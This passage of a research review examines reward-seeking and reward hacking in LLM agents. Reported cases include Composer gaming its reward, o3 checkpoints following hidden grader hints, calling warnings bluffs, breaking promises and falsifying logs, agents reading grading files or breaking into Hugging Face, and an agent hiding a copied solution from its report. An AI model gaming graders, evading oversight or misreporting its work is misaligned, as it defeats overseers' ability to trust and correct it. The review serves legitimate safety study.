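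Cursor uses a similar approach for its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a system that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of the agent every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

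Composer also exploited gaps in the reward. The system at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, avoiding a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The developers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

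Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulated environment does, because people who need working code will object when they don't get it. But users can only object to failures they can see. A programmer may soon notice that Composer has stopped editing files, but the simulated customer in the booking experiment could not see that the booking had failed.

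## What changes when the model is shown its score

An LLM agent usually has to infer its score from test reports, error messages and users' replies, but in some systems the model is shown its score after each attempt, before it makes the next one, much as an RL² agent is. Comparing the two should show what the score itself contributes, although most experiments change other things at the same time.

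### Scores in the prompt

In-context reinforcement learning (RL) happens within the model's context while its weights stay frozen. An RL² agent needs long training before it can do this. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a standard LLM could do it from a prompt alone. The model answers a task and receives a numerical score. It then gets the same task again, along with all its earlier answers, each followed by the word "Reward" and its score. An instruction tells it to try something different, to build on its highest-scoring answers, or to choose between the two.

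One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote each solution in steps and, with a different prompt, scored each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. A separate program checked the answers, but the model never saw the results. Within 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems when the instructions alternated between exploring and building on good answers, and 84% when it could choose between the two. It solved 47% with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and 44% with Reflexion, in which a model writes down what went wrong and reads those notes before the next attempt. With 50 independent attempts, it solved 49%.

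In a creative writing task, the model had to write four coherent paragraphs that ended in four unrelated sentences. It received a coherence score from 1 to 10, while a separate automated judge compared the final texts. The judge preferred the new method's texts to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and to Self-Refine's in 86%. Song, Moeini and colleagues had found that the model struggled to learn directly from the judge's comparisons, perhaps because the texts its own were compared with varied in quality. The coherence score was steadier and therefore more useful as feedback, although the final evaluation used the comparisons.

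The third task, ScienceWorld, is a text-based world of science experiments in which the agent earns points for completing subgoals. GPT-4.1 mini received these points along with the results of its actions, and after enough attempts it did about 20% better than with the other methods. This was the only task in which the model saw the score that the researchers used to judge it. In the other two, it saw a numerical proxy for success.

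The researchers also tested the method without the reward. In one variant they set every reward to 0, and in another they removed the rewards and told the model only to give a different answer each time. Performance dropped without the reward, and the second variant did significantly worse than the full method even when judged by its best attempt so far. The gains therefore did not come just from trying many different answers. But neither variant removes only the number. Setting every reward to 0 also marks every attempt as equally bad, and the other variant also drops the instruction to build on good answers.

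Song, Moeini and colleagues treat the comparison with Self-Refine and Reflexion as a test of numerical against verbal feedback. But the verbal feedback in these methods was the model's own criticism, which can be wrong, and Reflexion's prompts left out the earlier answers and their scores. A compiler message comes from outside the model and describes an actual fault, so these results give little reason to prefer a number to a test report. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that developers should train on a critique directly instead of reducing it to a number.

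A model that can see its payoffs may also give more weight to some than to others. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, had Claude 1.2 choose between slot machines, with its past winnings listed in the prompt. They then fitted a simple learning rule to its choices:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the model's expected payoff from a machine, r is the payoff just received, and α is the learning rate. They fitted α separately for payoffs above and below V, and got 0.86 for those above and 0.08 for those below. If V were $0.25, a payoff of $0.50 would raise it to $0.465, but a payoff of zero would lower it only to $0.23.

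Seven other language models showed a similar asymmetry, as did agents that Schubert and colleagues trained with meta-RL on this kind of task. The researchers suggest that the asymmetry may be rational, since meta-RL pushes agents towards the best possible strategy. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had chosen the machines, so the effect of a visible reward also depends on how the prompt describes it.

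### What the model sees from earlier attempts

Several groups have trained LLM agents over repeated attempts at one task, as RL² does. Unlike RL², they do not show the agent its past rewards as numbers, judging by their published prompts.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduces a method called LaMer, which trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, on up to three attempts at each task. The credit for an attempt includes a share of the rewards from later ones:

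G⁽ⁿ⁾ = g⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σ_{m>n} γ^(m−n) g⁽ᵐ⁾

Here g⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward for attempt n, and γ is 0.6 by default. The reward for a success is 10. If we ignore the smaller discount within each attempt, a failed first attempt gets a credit of 6 when the second attempt succeeds, so training can favour an attempt that fails but yields useful information.

After a failure, the model reads a record of what it did and is told in one line that it did not complete the task. It then writes a reflection with a new plan. On the next attempt, its context contains the record and the reflection, but no numerical score. In the game Minesweeper, the trained agent's success rate rose from 44.1% with one attempt to 74.4% with three. The best agent from ordinary RL started higher, at 52.0%, but reached only 55.1%.

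The researchers also varied what the model kept from earlier attempts. The table shows success rates within three attempts:

| Task | Kept only the record of actions and observations | Kept only the reflections | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 34.8% | 56.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 69.5% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 89.3% | 92.8% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone worked best on all three tasks, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused than the full record. This comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the outcome, because the series of attempts ends after a success. An agent with any record of an earlier attempt can infer that the attempt failed, as RLEF's models could when they received irrelevant test reports. Since LaMer's task reward is always 10 or 0, the line stating that the agent failed gives it the same information as the number would.

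In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce ORBIT, a method that keeps the entire transcript of earlier attempts and does not ask the model for reflections. Their formal description includes a reward after every action, but their published prompts contain only the game's own text, such as a message congratulating the agent on reaching the goal. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games and tested it on two new ones. On its third attempt at a maze, the model succeeded 55% of the time after ORBIT training, compared with 45% after ordinary RL and 22% before training. On its third attempt at Mastermind, a code-breaking game, ordinary RL lowered the success rate from 27% to 21%, while ORBIT raised it to 59%.

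In Mastermind, a reward that only marks a guess as right or wrong can give the agent very little information. In one version, the agent has to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities. If the agent learns only that its first guess is wrong, 119 remain. But the game's ordinary feedback also includes how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place. After one guess, this leaves about 23 possibilities on average. Most of what the agent can learn therefore comes from the ordinary feedback, whether or not it also sees the reward.

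In Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, the agent's memory of earlier attempts consists of the reflections it wrote. The published reflection prompt for household tasks has the same statement of failure as LaMer's. MAGE also trains agents to play against opponents whose strategies they are not told, so the agent has to work out an opponent's habits from its own notes. The reward for each attempt is its improvement on the one before:

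Rₙ = R(τₙ) − R(τₙ₋₁)

Here R(τₙ) is the score of attempt n, and the score before the first attempt counts as 0. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last score because the earlier ones cancel out. An agent can therefore use its early attempts to study its opponent without reducing its total reward. In WebShop, the share of tasks the agent had solved at least once rose from 66.4% after the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. Yang, Xu and colleagues varied the reward and the opponents, but not what the memory contained.

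| Method | Kept from earlier attempts | How the model learns its result | Test of what that adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with rewards (Song, Moeini and colleagues) | All answers | A number for each answer or step | Rewards set to 0 or removed, with other changes in the second case |
| LaMer | Actions, observations and reflections | A statement of failure | None |
| ORBIT | The full transcript | The game's own messages | None |
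| MAGE | Reflections | A statement of failure | None |

The three training methods show that a model can learn to make better use of its failures. None of them compares the same training with and without a score, so they don't establish that seeing one would help the model further.

### A scoring rule in plain sight

A model can use a scoring rule to predict how any attempt will score, while a score only shows how well a past attempt did. Suppose a grader gives a point for an even number. A model that answers 7 and sees a score of 0 cannot tell whether the point is for even numbers, larger numbers or numbers that aren't prime. A model that has read the rule can earn the point on its first try. In the two-lever problem, the score corresponds to the payoff of the first pull, and the rule corresponds to a message that names the better lever.

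Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research built a very simple test of what a model does with such a rule (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). In one example, the user asks for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of metadata in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A model from late in RL training reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

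*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares three versions of OpenAI's o3 on this kind of prompt. Two are checkpoints from early and late in a stage of RL that aimed only to improve capabilities. The third is the released model, which had also gone through safety training. The late checkpoint followed the grader's rule more often than the early one, and the released model followed it least often. The wording of the user's instruction had a large effect, but the late checkpoint still had the highest rate across wordings.

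To test whether the model used the metadata only because it stood out and so seemed meant to be used, the researchers renamed the reward field. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the rule when the field was called "score" or "grade". It did not follow the rule when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", for which a high value would be bad, so it was responding to what the field meant. The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable, which it decoded by reasoning alone.

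Telling the late checkpoint not to use the hint reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, even when the instructions became increasingly emphatic or said that using the hint would be misaligned. In another version, the prompt gave the percentage of responses that would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model was somewhat sensitive to this percentage, but it sometimes violated those instructions even when a check was almost certain. When the prompt warned that a human would read its reasoning after any violation, the model sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

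These results are hard to interpret because the prompts contradict themselves, so the model has to decide which parts to believe. The researchers describe the test as measuring which interpretations a model favours and how this changes over training. A model that thinks a warning is false may not be knowingly risking getting caught. Still, the late checkpoint often chose the interpretation that let it satisfy the grader, even when the prompt explicitly ruled this out.

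The released model's rate may be lower because safety training weakened its tendency to follow the grader, or because the training taught it to recognise such tests and behave well in them. In the comments below the post, one of the researchers bet that recognition plays a large part, because o3 often mentions such tests in its reasoning, but had not run an experiment to check this. Højmark and colleagues also found that sensitivity to the grader's preferences rose during capabilities training when they changed the model's beliefs by further training instead of through the prompt.

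The toy environment never gives the model a score, so the model has no results to learn from, and its behaviour depends on what it already tends to do when it finds out what a grader rewards. An untrained RL² network would have no basis for treating a field called "reward" differently from one called "cost", but a language model has already learned what these words mean, and RL can strengthen its tendency to act on them.

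### Reward hacking within the context

When a model can see its scores, it can also learn to exploit the grader without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context reward hacking. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several turns, cites 2024 work by Pan and colleagues and by McKee-Reid and colleagues for the term. The problem arises when one model both writes and judges an answer, according to the summary of Pan and colleagues' work in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). Over repeated revisions, the answer can come to suit the judge's quirks, so its score rises while its quality does not. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates reward hacking during training from reward hacking during use, and links the second kind to in-context RL.

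Feedback that improves a model's search is also likely to make exploitation easier. Suppose a top score requires three features, each of which appears independently in 10% of a model's answers. All three appear together in one answer in 1,000, so a model that sees only whether it got the top score needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the model instead sees a score that rises by one for each feature, and keeps every feature it finds while it looks for the rest, it needs about 18 attempts on average. The number of attempts falls by the same amount whether the three features make an answer correct or only exploit a flaw in the grader.

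A grader's flaws matter more if a model can reach them by small steps that each raise the score. Independent sampling would rarely find a flaw that needs an unusual combination of features, but a model that can see its scores may reach it gradually. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection among its answers, and revisions to a persistent prompt. It finds that distance from the model's original behaviour is not enough to rank these methods by vulnerability, and shows with a small example that the location of the flaw affects which outputs each method favours. We therefore cannot assume that reward hacking in context is always milder than reward hacking through training.

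*Reward Is Enough* provides some evidence that an imperfect score can still be useful. In the Game of 24, the model learned from scores it gave itself, yet the independent check showed that it solved far more problems. But a problem counted as solved if any of the 50 attempts was right, so the number solved would not fall if later answers became wrong while still scoring well. The writing task is a better test because a different judge compared the model's final text with the other methods' texts. The new method still did better, although both the score and the judgement came from language models, which may share some biases.

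In-context reward hacking can occur without a visible score. *COBALT* gives models incorrect test cases and lets them revise only their code, not the tests. A model that has written a correct program should therefore keep it despite failing these tests. Even recent models often changed their code to suit the faulty tests. Adding examples with incorrect feedback to the training data reduced this behaviour, but a considerable amount remained.

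In some of these cases, the model may be using the feedback as intended rather than trying to exploit the grader. If it trusts a faulty test, it may sincerely conclude that its program was wrong. The toy environment gives clearer evidence of exploitation, because the user states what the answer should be and the late checkpoint sometimes knowingly gives a different one. It also shows that a model can aim for a grader's approval before it has received any score.

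*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts a set of simple RL environments for language models, concludes that reward hacking results from optimising an imperfect measure with a capable model, not from a particular training method. If so, hiding the score would make a model less efficient at exploiting a flawed grader but would not remove the problem. Test reports also let a model compare its attempts, since a result such as seven tests passed out of ten is itself a score.

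A score puts attempts on a common scale. The model can then rank attempts that might be hard to compare from ordinary feedback, such as two drafts of a story, and build on the better one. The prompting experiments suggest that this improves search, but it would also help a model find and exploit a flaw in the grader. No experiment here gives one model the same flawed grader's feedback with and without the score, so the size of the effect on exploitation is unknown. Where the feedback already includes a clear verdict and detailed reasons, as in Mastermind, adding a score would probably have little effect on either search or exploitation.

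## How agents infer the grader behind the feedback

The prompts in the toy environment specified what the grader rewarded, but a coding agent normally has to guess. Suppose the agent can see two tests and its code passes both. This is good evidence about the code, but it is equally consistent with a grader that reruns those two tests, a grader that runs forty more, and a language model that reads the code and the agent's summary of its work. An agent that models the grader estimates which of these is likely and acts on that estimate.

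That view can change which action is best. Suppose the agent's work has a 50% chance of a good score, and it has time for one more improvement. Fixing an edge case would raise the chance to 70% if the grader is a hidden test suite, but only to 55% if it is a language model. Rewriting the summary would raise the chance to 80% with a language model and make no difference to a test suite. If p is the probability that the grader is a language model, the expected gains are

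edge case: 0.20(1 − p) + 0.05p
summary: 0.30p

The summary is the better choice when p is above 0.44. The agent learns little about p by rerunning the visible tests, because their results don't depend on the grader. It could learn more from the wording of the prompt, a file in the sandbox or the task's resemblance to earlier ones.

An agent could also learn to polish its summaries in tasks that look a certain way without representing a grader at all. In those tasks, it would behave the same as an agent that does represent one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, an agent that polishes its summaries out of habit is not reward-seeking, even if it scores highly.

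### Where beliefs about a grader come from

A language model learns something about graders before any RL. Its pretraining text almost certainly includes programming courses with hidden tests, papers about benchmarks and accounts of how companies train models. It can therefore predict that a coding task has hidden tests even if the task description doesn't mention them.

An agent can also investigate the grader during an episode. One model found a file called grader.py in its sandbox, saw that it checked for a particular way of parsing strings, and added that pattern to a program that didn't need it. Højmark and colleagues report that checkpoints of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples on evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the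 hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how they were scored.

Training with reward can also make an agent more likely to guess correctly about the grader, without showing it anything about the grader. Or the agent may only pick up a habit, such as writing long summaries.

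These sources need different remedies. Developers can stop an agent from reading grading files, but it may still expect hidden tests because of what it learned in pretraining. If RL has made a model quicker to think about graders, the model may also do so in tasks where it has no evidence of one.

### Metagaming during o3's training

In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the story to decide what their characters do. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) apply the term to a model that reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it may be wrong about the grader.

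The researchers' examples come from a late checkpoint of o3. Given a coding task it could not honestly complete, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In another scenario, it speculated that a language model might rate how believable its answer was, or that the training environment might look for certain keywords. It referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage, so the researchers could not easily tell which one it thought it was in.

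Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's capabilities training, which came before any safety training and included no alignment environments. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capabilities evaluations, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general rose on both types of evaluation, as counted by a monitoring model that read o3's reasoning. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar rise.

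Longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to mention graders, but it doesn't seem to explain the rise in metagaming. In a scenario called Log Falsification, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also did not become significantly better at distinguishing tests from real use when researchers asked it to afterwards. RL therefore seems to have changed how readily the model thought about tests more than its ability to recognise them.

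The rise also depended on incentives. In one scenario, the model learned that it was taking a test and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. References to the test increased over training. They did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

The model also began to use words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for graders and overseers outside the scenario. The researchers had to read many transcripts by hand to notice this, since a simple search for words like "reward" would have missed these cases. The model also searched its environment for a supposed grader more often, but its rate of misaligned actions in a survey scenario ended close to where it had started, and successful reward hacking in training remained very rare. More reasoning about graders therefore did not necessarily mean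 worse behaviour.

Safety training had very different effects across scenarios. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3, and includes the rates of misaligned actions where Schoen and Nitishinskaya give them for both models.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
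| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Test on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya caution that the apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to report the figures honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned to think about the grader without writing those thoughts down. They were still working on ways to tell the two apart.

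In real use, verbalised metagaming was rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates come from different models and are not directly comparable. They exclude any metagaming that the models did not verbalise.

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. On the evaluations by Højmark and colleagues, o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model can also write at length about a grader and then ignore it. To find out whether a belief about the grader affects behaviour, researchers need to change the belief and check whether the behaviour changes.

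### Changing beliefs by fine-tuning

As in the toy environment, a model may disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt, or recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test, and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Another model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. The model learns the claim much as it learned facts in pretraining, and the claim need not appear in the prompt. The documents describe what a grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so the model cannot copy the behaviour from them.

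Their first version did not work. They trained each model to serve a particular authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, so that they would know the right answer in advance. They then gave each model documents about a single authority's preferences, but the models changed their code by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. One model that served OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might learn what the grader rewards and assume that users want it too.

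The solution was to put two authorities in conflict. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on about 9,200 documents, half of them about each authority. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. The grader gap is

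gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where f is a feature such as list comprehensions, ¬f is the alternative, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. R is the share of outputs with feature f from the copy trained on the preferences in brackets. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the users has a gap of −1. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, even if it strongly favours list comprehensions, because both copies use them equally often.

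The researchers also calculate the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R/(1 − R)). The conversion matters when a rate is close to 0 or 1 and has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both 9 percentage points, but the first is an increase of 0.36 in log-odds and the second is an increase of 2.4.

Højmark and colleagues chose three features of code with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops immediately. The opposing authorities were OpenAI's leadership, language model users, and the fictional EU law. The law served as a control because it has no obvious importance to a coding model. They also compared these authorities with one another.

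### How the grader gap changed in o3

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of o3 from its capabilities training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities, all three features and both directions. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other authorities. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

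This comparison makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply more responsive to what they had read about any authority, since the other gaps might then have widened too. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or recalled more of them by reasoning for longer, but neither adequately explained the rise.

The rise was clearest on short Python problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller and less certain on a set of ordinary agentic coding exercises. The researchers suggest that these exercises may elicit less reward-seeking, or that the models recalled the documents less often while doing them. This is a significant gap in the evidence, because the exercises are closer than the short problems to the way a coding agent edits and tests its work.

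Preferences about quotation marks matter little in themselves, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The model then receives a coding task that requires a restricted tool. To gain the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool, so it can complete the task only by breaking its promise.

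| o3 checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The gap is also much larger for the late checkpoint on a version of Log Falsification, in which the model has to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences.

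The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it was fine-tuned on the documents, and its behaviour stayed roughly the same when it came to believe that the grader rewarded completion. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most cases, even though the documents said that the leadership wanted the task completed. A developer who saw only those honest runs might have concluded that the model valued keeping promises.

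In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that these would fail if it kept its promise. It made the promise and broke it. It also wrote that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed, which was not one of the preferences the documents were written to instil. The transcript alone does not show whether that belief came from pretraining, from its RL or from the scenario itself.

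Unlike an RL² agent, these o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour because of what they had read, without receiving any reward from the supposed grader. The early and late checkpoints trained on the same documents, so the difference between them suggests that the intervening RL made the model more likely to act on a belief about the grader, whatever that belief was.

### Checking the measurement

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues returned to the three models they had trained from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to serve the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to serve users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, partly because the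 original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to get high scores by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original models on short Python problems, using the choice between comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Average grader gap, original | Average grader gap, reward hacker |
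|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, and using comprehensions is not a way to cheat, so the reward hackers' gaps should not have grown if they had learned only a trick for changing test files. Before seeing these results, Redwood's researchers also had the impression that the gpt-oss model had become more strongly reward-seeking than the Kimi model. The Kimi result is harder to interpret because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

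Højmark and colleagues say they had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean that the fine-tuning failed. The trend over training comes from a single run of o3, mostly on short tasks. More capable models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would act on it. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, and this distinction is part of the dispute over what the findings mean.

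### Grader awareness inside Claude models

Anthropic has looked for beliefs about graders in its models' activations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a detailed study of coding environments used in training. The study used another version of the model, so the results may not hold exactly for the released one.

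The researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's text in each episode and used a natural language autoencoder to turn the model's activations into descriptions in words. Another Claude model read the descriptions alongside the transcript and judged whether the model was aware of a grader without saying so. It called the awareness "nominal" if the model only registered that a grader existed, and "exploitative" if the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions. Most cases were nominal.

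Both forms of awareness were much more common in environments where Anthropic thought the model was at high risk of exploiting a language-model grader, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Both forms increased in these environments during training, with nominal awareness increasing more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes.

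The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, so the researchers checked its output with probes. They compared the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations on similar phrases that mentioned training and grading, and used the differences to find directions associated with grader awareness. Activations lay further along these directions in the high-risk environments, and further still in the episodes the autoencoder picked out. The researchers also tried a third tool, a sparse autoencoder, but found no usable features for grader awareness.

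One transcript from Mythos 5 shows what such tools may add. A coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the repository's history, which its instructions did not forbid it to use. It copied a detail from the solution and justified this as sensible engineering. At that point, the autoencoder's description of the agent's activations referred to reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. The agent's final report mentioned neither the solution nor the repository's history. The description suggests that the model knew its justification was a rationalisation, but a single output from a fallible tool cannot establish that.

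Anthropic steered the model against grader awareness in the high-risk environments to test whether that awareness affected its behaviour. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when the researchers steered against the idea of a style that exploits a language-model judge. The training had therefore rewarded habits that depended partly on the model's representation of a grader.

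Anthropic interprets the effects as mainly presentational. The researchers saw little change in how the model solved its tasks, though they measured only the three habits, and they saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The study does not show whether training that encourages grader awareness also makes a model more willing to exploit success criteria. Anthropic notes that a more direct test would be to steer the model towards grader awareness and check whether it exploits those criteria more.

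The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts from real use inside Anthropic, so some features of the training environments must prompt it. But when the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common while grader awareness fell only modestly. The habits therefore also depend on other features of the prompts. Some may be triggered by how a task looks, like the agent's habit of polishing its summary.

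Related findings from other Claude models measure different things. Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, counts written references to a grader that the prompt had not mentioned. Such references already appeared in most long agentic coding episodes at the start of RL. Their rate stayed fairly constant during RL and, on a set of matched coding tasks, was similar to that of Claude Opus 5. In alignment environments, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

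In o3, verbalised metagaming rose during capabilities RL, which suggests that reward strengthened it. In Mythos 5.1, most of the tendency was present before the RL began, so it must have come from earlier training, though the card does not specify whether that was pretraining or a stage between pretraining and the RL.

A model can often look for what the grader will check and still rarely earn reward by cheating. On a large group of agentic coding environments, Mythos 5.1 obtained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Yet on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, Anthropic flagged attempts to find answers or hidden tests outside the task's own materials in at least a fifth of episodes.

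## Learned habits, proxy goals or reward-seeking

An agent that edits a failing test may be repeating something that worked in training, pursuing a pass for its own sake, or trying to satisfy a grader it has inferred. If the edit scores well, training strengthens all three. As *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out, motives that score as well as possible all lead to the same behaviour in training. Højmark and colleagues cite an RL agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to run right rather than to look for the coin, which only made a difference once the coin was somewhere else.

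The rival accounts of what LLM agents learn make different predictions about how agents will behave when feedback is missing or false, or when the grader and the task conflict.

### Reward as reinforcement

One view is that reward strengthens whatever computation led to a high-scoring action, and need not become something the agent pursues. Suppose a robot receives a reward whenever it puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise litter and close the gripper. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training strengthened computations about litter. This argument applies even when the agent can see its reward, unlike the argument that a model can't pursue a reward it never sees.

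Training can select for high reward without producing agents that aim for it, contrary to a common objection. It selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets its reward only when litter reaches the bin, an agent that aims to get litter into the bin scores as well as one that aims for reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but few people have that as their main goal.

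Reward hacking is compatible with this view, because writing a test's expected outputs into a program is still a way of completing the task, though an unintended one. An agent that pursued reward itself would prefer a high reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But an agent can choose actions for the score they will earn without tampering with the score, so this result is compatible with Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

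Defenders of this view now consider reward-seeking more likely than they did in 2022. In an early version of the view, an agent would form other goals before it could think about reward, so reward would come too late to become its main goal. But language models already know what rewards and graders are when RL begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore come before a successful action, and training can strengthen them like any other thoughts. Defenders would count it as a failed prediction if ordinary RL produced a system that chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

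### The reply from meta-RL

The main reply is that a training algorithm can produce a system that pursues reward even if the algorithm itself does not. A variant of the two-lever problem shows how this can happen. The better lever gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1, but before each pull there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the levers swap places.

A network with no input, trained while the left lever is better, learns to pull left. If the levers' payoffs are then swapped, it keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. A recurrent network that receives its past choices and rewards can adapt to the swap with its weights frozen. After a long run of payoffs, the ideal agent is almost certain that it has the better lever. Three failures in a row reduce its confidence to 52%, and a fourth to 11%, so it switches. Training can therefore produce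 a network that behaves as if it had a model of the levers, even though the training algorithm contains no such model.

This reply still partly holds when the reward is hidden. Suppose the network receives only the lamp signal from the earlier example, which matches the payoff 80% of the time. The ideal agent now switches after six dark lamps in a row instead of four failures. It still adapts without further training and raises a reward it never observes. A network could do even better if an input identified the better lever, since it could then switch before any failure.

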